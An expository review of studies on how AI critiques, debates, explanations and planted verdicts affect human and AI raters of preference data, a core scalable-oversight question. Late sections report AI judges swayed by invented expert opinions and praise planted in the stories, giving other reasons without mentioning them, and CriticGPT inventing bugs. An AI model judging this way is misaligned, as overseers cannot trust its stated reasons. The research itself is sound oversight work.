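If people won't check advice unprompted, a designer can make them think first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this, which they called cognitive forcing. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. In one design, people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. A second made them wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only on request.

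Together, the three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and explanation straight away. Because this result combines all three designs, it doesn't establish how much deciding first contributes by itself. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. A developer who hired raters without considering this might see a smaller effect, and raters who dislike the interface may leave.

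*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), which studied people answering hard questions with a chatbot's help, offers some support for having people attempt an answer before they see the AI's. It reports that Bansal and colleagues had found people and AI less effective together when people saw the AI's answer and reasons before making their own attempt. Participants in the 2022 study made similar remarks in their notes. This evidence is informal, but it comes from a task with a language model.

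According to MIT IDE's *2026 Annual Conference Report* (2026), a newer test by Renée Richardson Gosline's group found that asking people to state their own rationale before acting changed their behaviour without slowing them much. That addresses the objection about time, but the change in behaviour may be good or bad. When Wilson and Schooler's students stated their reasons first, their ratings of jam moved away from the experts'. For questions of taste, it seems safer to ask raters for a first choice without a justification.

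For comparison queries, the rater would record one preference label before seeing the AI's verdict and another after. This saves no time, but it gives the developer an unaided label for every pair, free of errors caused by the verdict.

Deciding before seeing the hint may also lead raters to rely on it too little, because people can become attached to an answer once they have given it. A rater who picked the answer with the wrong Moon date may discount a correct warning. A developer could keep the labels from before and after the hint, and use the second only when the hint concerns something checkable.

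Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure, typically one in which people decided before seeing the advice, and only four showed people the advice from the start. (Some studies used both.) If deciding first reduces over-reliance, most of these experiments may underestimate how much people would rely on advice in an ordinary display.

### Explanations across many experiments

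*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, though they tended to do better than people without AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as comparison queries do. Combinations did better than either alone when people were already more accurate than the AI, perhaps because such people were better at deciding when to trust it.

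AI explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) also found that AI predictions improved people's performance and that adding explanations did not improve it further.

Positive and negative effects can cancel out, leaving an average near zero. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by four points in the half of experiments where people can check them easily, and lower it by four in the rest. The average effect is zero, but a developer could gain four points by using explanations only when they are easy to check. In their smaller review, Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results. Attempts to improve people's reliance on AI, including explanations, helped in seven studies, hurt in five and had no explicit effect in six.

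Most of the experiments in the meta-analyses also used older systems, whose explanations were often lists of important features or words highlighted in colour. Prose from a current language model is easier to read and more persuasive. The experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 give no sign that this has made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

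## AI critiques and arguments for both answers

A critique points out flaws without recommending an answer, unlike the explanations in decision support. Researchers proposed critiques as an aid for raters because a flaw is often easier to confirm than to find. For example, a rater looking for a wrong date in an 800-word answer has to check every date, but only one if a critique has pointed it out.

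### More flaws found in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this at OpenAI. Raters read a passage, a request such as "Summarize the story's setting" and a short summary written in response, then listed every flaw they could find. In one example, the summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story took place in a video game.

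An AI wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others, and a third set came from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Some raters worked alone, while others saw eight AI critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

| Measure | Unaided | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of AI summaries (1–7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
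| Raters who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws listed per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Raters who saw AI critiques listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious. The result for summaries with hidden flaws is the most convincing because each of them had a known flaw.

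As with the AI marks on translations, the lower ratings may partly be a correction. But the model had to critique even perfect summaries, and raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Based on the last two rows of the table, the number of invalid flaws per misleading summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, because raters listed more flaws while the share that were valid hardly changed.

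### Real and invented bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code, where mistakes are usually less a matter of opinion. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to quote lines from a program and comment on what was wrong with them. To get programs with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, the contractors checked that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

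CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. For naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. In one published example, it correctly spotted that a program's check on file locations was insecure, but then criticised the program for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best preference labels.

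They also gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. The edited critiques were more complete than those written by people working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, mostly because contractors deleted comments. Contractors added their own comments less often. A person can therefore clean up an AI critique before a rater sees it, but at 50 minutes per program this would be expensive.

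McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of them not code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Other reviewers who rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

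The 18-point gap doesn't measure how much the critiques improved reviewers' judgment. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, so they may already have been worse. Some reviewers may also have accepted complaints that they would have dismissed on reflection. Separating these effects would require a second set of reviewers to judge the answers CriticGPT selected without seeing the critiques, and someone to check which complaints were right.

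### Criticising one answer more than the other

In both studies, people judged one output at a time. When people compare two outputs, a critique can sway their choice even if every sentence in it is true.

Suppose Moon answer A gives the wrong year, and answer B says all three Apollo 11 astronauts walked on the surface, when one stayed in orbit. The errors are about equally serious. If the critique says only "Answer A has the wrong year", B appears to have no errors and the rater will probably choose it. A critique that names both errors can still mislead if it adds that A omits the landing site and doesn't explain why the rocks mattered, when B has the same two gaps. Every statement is true, but A appears to have three faults and B one.

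Saunders and colleagues' results suggest how much critiquing only one answer could bias a comparison. Their raters gave AI summaries 5.6 points unaided and 4.9 with critiques. If a critique had the same effect on one answer in a pair, two answers that deserved 5.6 each would get 4.9 and 5.6. In an earlier trial, raters also listed more flaws when they saw more critiques, with 0.74 flaws per summary unaided, 1.06 with four AI critiques and 1.31 with eight.

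Criticising both answers doesn't guarantee balance, since an AI may be better at spotting some kinds of flaw than others. Suppose it finds 90% of factual errors but only 30% of important omissions. Answer A has two factual errors, and B has four omissions that are each just as serious. On average, the critique lists 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 flaws in A and 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 in B, so A looks worse even though it is the better answer. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models' answers were harder to criticise usefully, even among answers in which people had found a flaw. If a strong model wrote one answer and a weak model wrote the other, a critic would therefore be more likely to miss flaws in the strong model's answer.

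A developer can measure how much criticising only one answer sways raters by taking pairs that unaided raters split evenly on and randomly choosing which answer the critique covers. If 40% of raters pick A when only A is criticised and 60% pick A when only B is, the choice of target changes A's share by 20 percentage points.

Neither OpenAI team ran that test, but both tried critiques on pairs of outputs, with disappointing results. Saunders and colleagues started with comparisons, using the combined judgment of five unaided raters as the reference label. Critiques written by people significantly improved a single rater's accuracy. The gains from AI critiques were small and could have been due to chance, and the team dropped the task because it needed too much labeling. The reference label may have hidden some of the benefit, because a rater would have been marked wrong for acting on a critique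 that exposed an error all five unaided raters had missed.

McAleese and colleagues used a better reference label, which was whether a solution to a hard programming problem passed the problem's tests. Contractors saw one passing and one failing solution, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to choose the one that worked without running the code. The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, and they suspect that the bugs left in the failing ones were too subtle for a critic that made only one attempt. A current model would catch more of them, so this result is better evidence about weak critics than about critiques in general.

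A small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) has the opposite problem, an apparent effect with no reference label to show which ratings were more accurate. Four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper can't establish much, but anchoring on a shared critique would produce this narrower range, a possibility the researchers raise themselves.

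### A case for each answer

The obvious remedy is to give the rater an argument for each answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this with arguments written by people in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. In the study, 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Professional writers who had read the story had argued for each answer in at most 500 characters and picked up to three supporting quotes. The writers earned a larger bonus for persuading someone to choose a wrong answer than a right one.

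About half of the questions had a wrong option that passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. On these questions, people were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the story and quotes, and 71.7% with the story, quotes and arguments. As in the later fact-checking study, evidence improved accuracy, but adding reasoning did not improve it further.

The experiment also found that for every ten extra words in an argument, the share of people choosing that answer rose by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with people who saw only the story. At that rate, an argument 40 words longer than the opposing one would gain about five points from length alone. Arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so giving weight to length couldn't have improved accuracy. Each extra quote added 4.2 points when people saw the arguments as well as the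 story. Showing both sides therefore doesn't remove these biases unless the two arguments are also similar in length and number of quotes.

Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 had never used the conflicting arguments or had stopped after finding them misleading. These workers were no less accurate than those who did use the arguments.

Perhaps the arguments failed because neither writer replied to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. They kept only the 16 most accurate of the 32 raters in a trial run. Raters could decline to answer, and in a later phase the researchers rewarded this more when a rater was unsure. The table gives the results after the counter-arguments.

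| What raters saw besides the story | Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | Small | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotes and both sides' arguments | Small | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotes | Large | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotes and both sides' arguments | Large | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy under either reward. Two people who checked a sample rated the arguments for right answers as better than those for wrong answers, so the raters had a useful difference in quality but didn't benefit from it. With the large reward, the arguments seem mainly to have turned a few right answers into refusals, though that difference could also be due to chance.

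### An AI that is right three times in four

The raters in these two experiments didn't know which answer an AI favoured. Someone who does know may read both arguments with that answer in mind. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 192 people and GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, the model got three of each person's four questions right.

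People first guessed alone and stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then questioned the chatbot freely and gave a final answer. Before the conversation, half of them read two arguments by the same model, one for each answer.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People who talked to the AI | 69% |
| People who read both arguments and talked to the AI | 73% |
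| The AI alone | 75% |

The four-point difference between the aided groups isn't evidence of an overall benefit, because the improvement from first to final answer didn't differ significantly between them. Only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the AI alone (p = 0.003, versus p = 0.37 for the group with them), but this doesn't show that the two groups differed significantly from each other.

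Recchia and colleagues found that people who read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer. The average shift in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong) was 1.07 with the arguments and 1.60 without them. Those shifts would take someone who began at 50% to 74% and 83%, respectively.

In an unplanned analysis, people who read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong (p < 0.001), with no comparable loss on the questions it got right. General distrust of the AI wouldn't produce that pattern. If the arguments had only made people return to their first guesses more often, accuracy would have fallen, because those guesses were right 55% of the time and the AI was right 75% of the time.

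The evidence for better discrimination is still weak. The AI got only one question wrong for each person, and people answered correctly in 72 of these 192 cases. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation, so these people may have been following it rather than resisting it. A planned test of whether the arguments made people more selective in how far they moved towards the AI's answer found no significant effect.

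The arguments made people's stated probabilities less accurate. Their average Brier score, which rises with the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for people who hadn't read the arguments. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confidently deferring to the AI helped because the AI was usually right, and that the result might reverse with a worse AI. A developer who records only A or B would not detect the loss of accuracy, but it would matter where raters record how strongly they prefer an answer.

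An AI's accuracy also explains much of a more favourable result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge claims about the disease. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and in others one copy argued for one side. Participants could question the AI in both formats. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two sides and fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. People with mainstream views switched from a correct first answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser, compared with 8.6% of sessions with the two-sided debate.

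But the researchers assigned the single adviser to the wrong side about half the time. From their detailed results, people were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. If people reacted in the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would score

0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%

That is slightly above the 70.1% for two-sided debate, and a single adviser would match debate if it were right about 70% of the time. So the experiment is good evidence that hearing a second side protects people from an unreliable adviser, but it doesn't show that they would do better with two sides than with a capable model that argues for its own answer.

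### More research and more confidence

Participants in the first Recchia study had about seven minutes per question and no outside sources. A second study, reported in the published version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), gave people far more opportunity to catch the AI's mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the freelancers knew it was usually but not always right. Half also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

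The guidance didn't help. People were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. Law, medical and language experts thought only 39% of the guiding questions about the AI's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

On average, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, including when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. One participant who had become more sure of a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

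That reasoning can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search would expose 30% of its wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If a search finds nothing wrong, the chance that the AI is right rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. But confidence in the wrong answers that the search exposes should fall to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. In the study it rose, which means that people gave too much weight to an unsuccessful search or to details that fitted the AI's answer. Only twelve of the 48 questions had wrong AI answers, so a few questions with misleading information on the web could have contributed to the rise.

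Recchia and colleagues also had ten people do the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, the same as the aided groups, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people can provide only a hint, but the AI's answers may have made good and bad researchers score more alike. In a preference dataset, this would look like better agreement between raters.

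Everyone in the main study saw an argument for only one answer, so the study didn't test whether an opposing argument would have prevented the rise in confidence. An opposing argument would at least have given people something specific to look up. Recchia and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that they knew of no published test in which people did better with a more elaborate method than with a leading model that simply argued for the answer it favoured.

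### When a second side corrects a tilt

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether the solutions were right. Adding a critic to argue the opposing side raised the judge's score by 7–16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, judges checked less when there was a critic and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. These results suggest that both conditions matter, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and people may behave differently from AI judges.

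The critic in that experiment could agree with the solution, whereas arguments for both answers always include a case for the worse one. If Moon answer A has the wrong year and B has no faults, an AI told to defend A has to emphasize its warmth or invent a problem with B. Showing the two arguments in boxes of equal size then makes the answers look closer in quality than they are. A critic that can report "no serious error found" avoids this, but the original bias returns whenever the critic overlooks something.

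Two-sided text should therefore help most when the first text omits a fact the rater can check. In the pair with one error each, a critique of A alone favours B. Adding "B has three astronauts on the surface, but only two landed" removes that unfair advantage, and the rater can confirm it in a few seconds. Two-sided text helps less when the rater can't check either side, as with many of the legal and Lojban questions. A rater who reads two fluent arguments on such a question learns mainly that the AI can argue for anything. Trusting the AI less will improve the labels only if the rater had been trusting it too much. At Google DeepMind, a pair of opposed outputs removed both the benefit of right verdicts and the harm of wrong ones.

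A rater who doubts a critique could also ask for a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports success with this in experiments with people. It suggests that each further level moves attention from details to general principles and turns the task into a comparison, which people find easier. That may suit a long argument that nobody can check line by line, but it would draw a rater of the Moon answers away from the date, which is the detail that matters.

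On questions of taste, "A is warmer" and "B gets to the point sooner" may both be true, and the rater still has to decide which matters more. Adding the second statement cancels the first one's push toward A, but the developer could have avoided that push by showing neither.

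## AI raters that describe the differences first

AI models now produce many preference labels. GPT-4, for example, scored about 256,000 answers for UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A developer who writes instructions for an AI rater faces a similar choice to one who designs a screen for human raters. The developer can ask the AI to score the answers straight away or to describe them first.

In the second case, the rater writes its own hint. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so a description can change the scores that follow. If the model first writes that Moon answer A is richer, it may be more likely to prefer A, whether or not it also notices the wrong year.

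### Two prompts and the chatbots they trained

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested six prompts for AI raters. These two come closest to the choice between scoring directly and describing first:

| Part of the prompt | "Pair-Basic" | "Pair-Explained" |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The conversation and both answers | The same |
| First step | None | Give the pros and cons of both answers, as briefly as possible |
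| Warning about order | None | The order of the answers must not affect the judgment |
| Scores | 0 to 9 for each answer | 0 to 9 for each answer |

He and colleagues describe the second prompt as highlighting differences, but a rater could list each answer's pros and cons without stating a difference. The warning about order is a second change, but it probably matters little because they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

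The researchers used each prompt's scores to build a preference dataset, trained the same small chatbot on each dataset, and tested the resulting chatbots on five benchmarks. They didn't compare the labels with reference labels. GPT-4 models grade the answers on three of the benchmarks, and the other two have fixed solutions. Before this training, the chatbot averaged 34.0 out of 100.

| Prompt | Llama as rater | Qwen as rater | Llama, other questions |
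|---|---|---|---|
| Score one answer at a time | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Score two together (Pair-Basic) | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Pros and cons, then score two (Pair-Explained) | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Checklist, then score two | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

(The study prints 41.70 for Pair-Basic in the last column, but the five scores behind it average 41.34.)

Describing the answers first raised the average by 0.3 and 0.6 points in two tests and lowered it by 0.6 in the third. He et al. don't report how much the results would vary if they repeated the training, so these changes aren't evidence that describing the answers first helps or harms. The prompts also mostly produced the same labels, so the chatbots had little room to differ.

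Scoring one answer at a time did best in all three tests, beating Pair-Basic by 1.3 to 2.2 points. The checklist scored below Pair-Basic in all three and worst in the first and third. A much smaller model wrote the checklist's questions, so its low scores may be due to those questions rather than to checklists in general.

### Surface differences in a comparison

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason why separate scoring might work better. The study tested now-obsolete models on misleading and ordinary pairs of answers. In the 319 misleading pairs, the worse answer looked good but didn't do what the user had asked. The ordinary pairs came from a standard benchmark, with 1,131 human judgments as reference labels.

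| Method | GPT-3.5, misleading | GPT-4o, misleading | GPT-3.5, ordinary | GPT-4o, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer separately | 52.4% | 87.8% | 51.6% | 52.3% |
| Compare directly | 36.1% | 85.9% | 60.7% | 69.4% |
| Explain, then compare | 31.7% | 83.1% | 61.5% | 67.5% |
| Analyze each separately, then compare | 54.2% | 86.2% | 61.4% | 69.5% |

On the misleading pairs, GPT-3.5 did worse than guessing when it compared the answers directly, and worse still when it explained its reasoning first. On ordinary pairs, direct comparison worked better than scoring each answer separately. Part of that advantage may come from ties between separate scores, but comparison also did better on a third dataset that didn't allow ties.

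One user asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. Answer A listed many uses of AI, and answer B described one robot vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 compared the two, it chose A for its breadth. When it analyzed each answer alone, it found that A had ignored the request for a single example, and it chose B. An answer's breadth stands out only next to a narrower answer, much as small differences in degree look larger to people who see both options.

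Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that had led GPT-3.5 to wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the model correctly described the weaknesses of the answer it went on to choose. Better descriptions alone wouldn't have fixed those cases, because the model gave the weaknesses too little weight.

To fix this, they had the model analyze each answer without seeing the other, then compare the two using both analyses. Separating the analyses helped GPT-3.5, which scored only 37.6% when it wrote them with both answers in view. GPT-4o scored 86.2% either way. Comparing answers directly instead of scoring them separately had also lowered GPT-4o's score by only two points, compared with 16 for GPT-3.5, so current models may gain little from separate analysis on pairs like these.

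Another weakness of describing differences is that the description changes with every pair. A rater might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone and C to A for length. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shifting standards by having AI raters compare six answers to each question in every pairing and in both orders. When the answers were close in quality, even the best rater, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave inconsistent verdicts in the two orders on 25% of pairs. These inconsistencies fell by 16% when raters wrote one rubric per question and reused it for every pair.

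The corresponding figure for people on close pairs was 33%. Neither result measures accuracy, and the figure for people also includes ordinary disagreement, because different people judged the two orders.

### Rubrics from outside

A rubric's content can matter far more than whether the rater uses one. *RubricBench* tested AI raters on 1,147 comparison queries under three conditions.

| AI rater | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
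|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

These gains would be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers had picked pairs that were hard in some way, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. But the people who wrote the rubrics saw only the user's request, not the answers, so they couldn't simply describe the winner.

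One user asked what 120,000 in savings would amount to after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required an answer to ask for the rate. An AI-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that invented a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate. An AI rater that followed the AI-written rubric carefully would therefore choose the wrong answer.

A good rubric didn't guarantee a good verdict either. In another case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The AI rater wrote that answer B failed this requirement but still chose B for its better explanation. GPT-3.5 had made the same kind of mistake with its own descriptions.

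*PReMISE* (2026) reports a much smaller gain on other data. Choosing criteria by how well they predicted human preferences raised AI raters' accuracy on pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%. Answers designed to exploit a rubric could still score highly, even when the rubric produced high agreement.

A rubric can also fail to determine a winner, as when A is more accurate and B has better style. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) gave six AI raters exact results on five criteria and told them not to name a winner when the criteria conflicted. The raters named one anyway in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the two swapped places, that answer had won on more criteria, and the instructions explicitly banned choosing on that basis. A rater that counts criteria also gives extra weight to any attribute that the rubric splits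 into two criteria.

Models that reasoned at length before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. They did worse when they had to read and score the answers themselves. When shown pairs that four human raters agreed were conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, named a winner 16 times out of 45. A developer who wants a winner on such pairs should state how much each criterion counts, or the rater will use its own weights.

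### Explanations and verdicts from outside

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how adding an explanation affects AI raters' judgments of the same answer. Fourteen raters saw an image, a question about it and one answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Another model had written explanations supporting every answer, including the wrong ones.

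| Average over 14 AI raters | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong answers | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Rejected right answers | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 58.3% | About 56.6% |

The explanations made raters more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, but on average didn't clearly change how well raters told the two apart. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain explanations. The effect doesn't come from extra text alone, because generic text with no reasons in it made raters slightly more likely to reject answers, and an explanation for a different question made them much more likely to reject them.

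About 53% of the answers in this test were wrong. If only 20% had been wrong, accuracy would have risen from about 70% to 76% with the same rejection rates. As in the used-car study, accepting more answers would then have looked like better judgment.

The effects also varied between raters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation, although Luna shifted towards acceptance on a second dataset. Telling raters to be conservative helped on average, but one model improved by 23 points and another got slightly worse.

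Cai and colleagues tested answers one at a time, not in pairs. If a rater were comparing two answers and only one had an explanation, the rater would probably favour that one, much as a critique of only one answer counts against it. If both had equally plausible explanations, their effects might largely cancel out.

A verdict alone can also change an AI rater's judgment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* describes a test in which GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three categories. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong category as an earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 switched to that wrong category on 17 of the 167 messages it had sorted correctly without the verdict. It also sorted another 222 messages that an older system had sorted wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could.

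Analyzing first did not reliably protect AI raters from the influence of earlier verdicts. In a separate test on one text, a note containing a low earlier score reduced GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. When the prompt also required a step-by-step analysis, the rating fell by 0.63 points. A warning to ignore earlier verdicts didn't help in this test, but it removed the average loss of accuracy with the 219 messages.

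No More Marking, which runs writing assessments for schools, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make 398 comparisons among 48 stories by ten-year-olds. The model listed each story's technical features, with quotations, before choosing. No More Marking then added the opinions of two invented experts, who always preferred the story that teachers had judged weaker. The model changed 75% of its decisions to match the experts, and then agreed with the teachers only 15% of the time.

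The test used one old model and a small set of stories, and the experts gave no reasons. The experts were also never right, so the test can't show whether the model would follow good advice more often than bad. Following two experts isn't foolish if nothing in the prompt suggests they are fake. The model was also inconsistent without a hint, changing 23% of its decisions when the order of the stories was swapped.

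In a further trial, the organisation put similar comments at the end of the stories themselves. The model switched to the story with the praise and cited the other story's spelling and disconnected plot as its reasons, without mentioning the comments. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports the same pattern for labels beside the answers. AI raters favoured answers marked as new or as written by an expert, often without citing the label in their reasons. A developer who checks an AI rater's reasons for bias could miss a hint that decided the verdict.

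### AI raters as a guide to human ones

Explanations had a similar effect on people in the used-car study, possibly because people skip checks to save effort. An AI rater doesn't get tired or bored, yet plausible explanations still sway it, so raters can accept bad arguments for reasons other than laziness. The causes may still differ between people and AI raters, because an AI rater has no experience of being busy and processes an explanation as more text in its prompt.

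Highlighting a date saves effort for a person reading two 800-word answers, but it saves little for a model that reads both in seconds. Hints for AI raters make more sense when they add something the model lacks, such as a source it can't search for or an expert's list of what a good answer needs.

A developer can also prevent priming from the previous pair by starting each comparison in an empty conversation. This makes hints easier to test, because the same model can judge a pair once with the hint and once without it, with no memory of its first verdict, whereas a person may stick to an earlier answer.

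An AI rater can label a whole dataset with one prompt, so a misleading sentence in that prompt can bias its judgment of every pair. Some human raters would resist such a hint, as many translators did when shown false error marks, but the same model mostly repeats its mistake when run again.

AI raters are a poor substitute for people in testing a new interface. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the same explanations moved some models towards acceptance and others towards rejection, so a developer's prediction of the effect on people would depend on which model they used.
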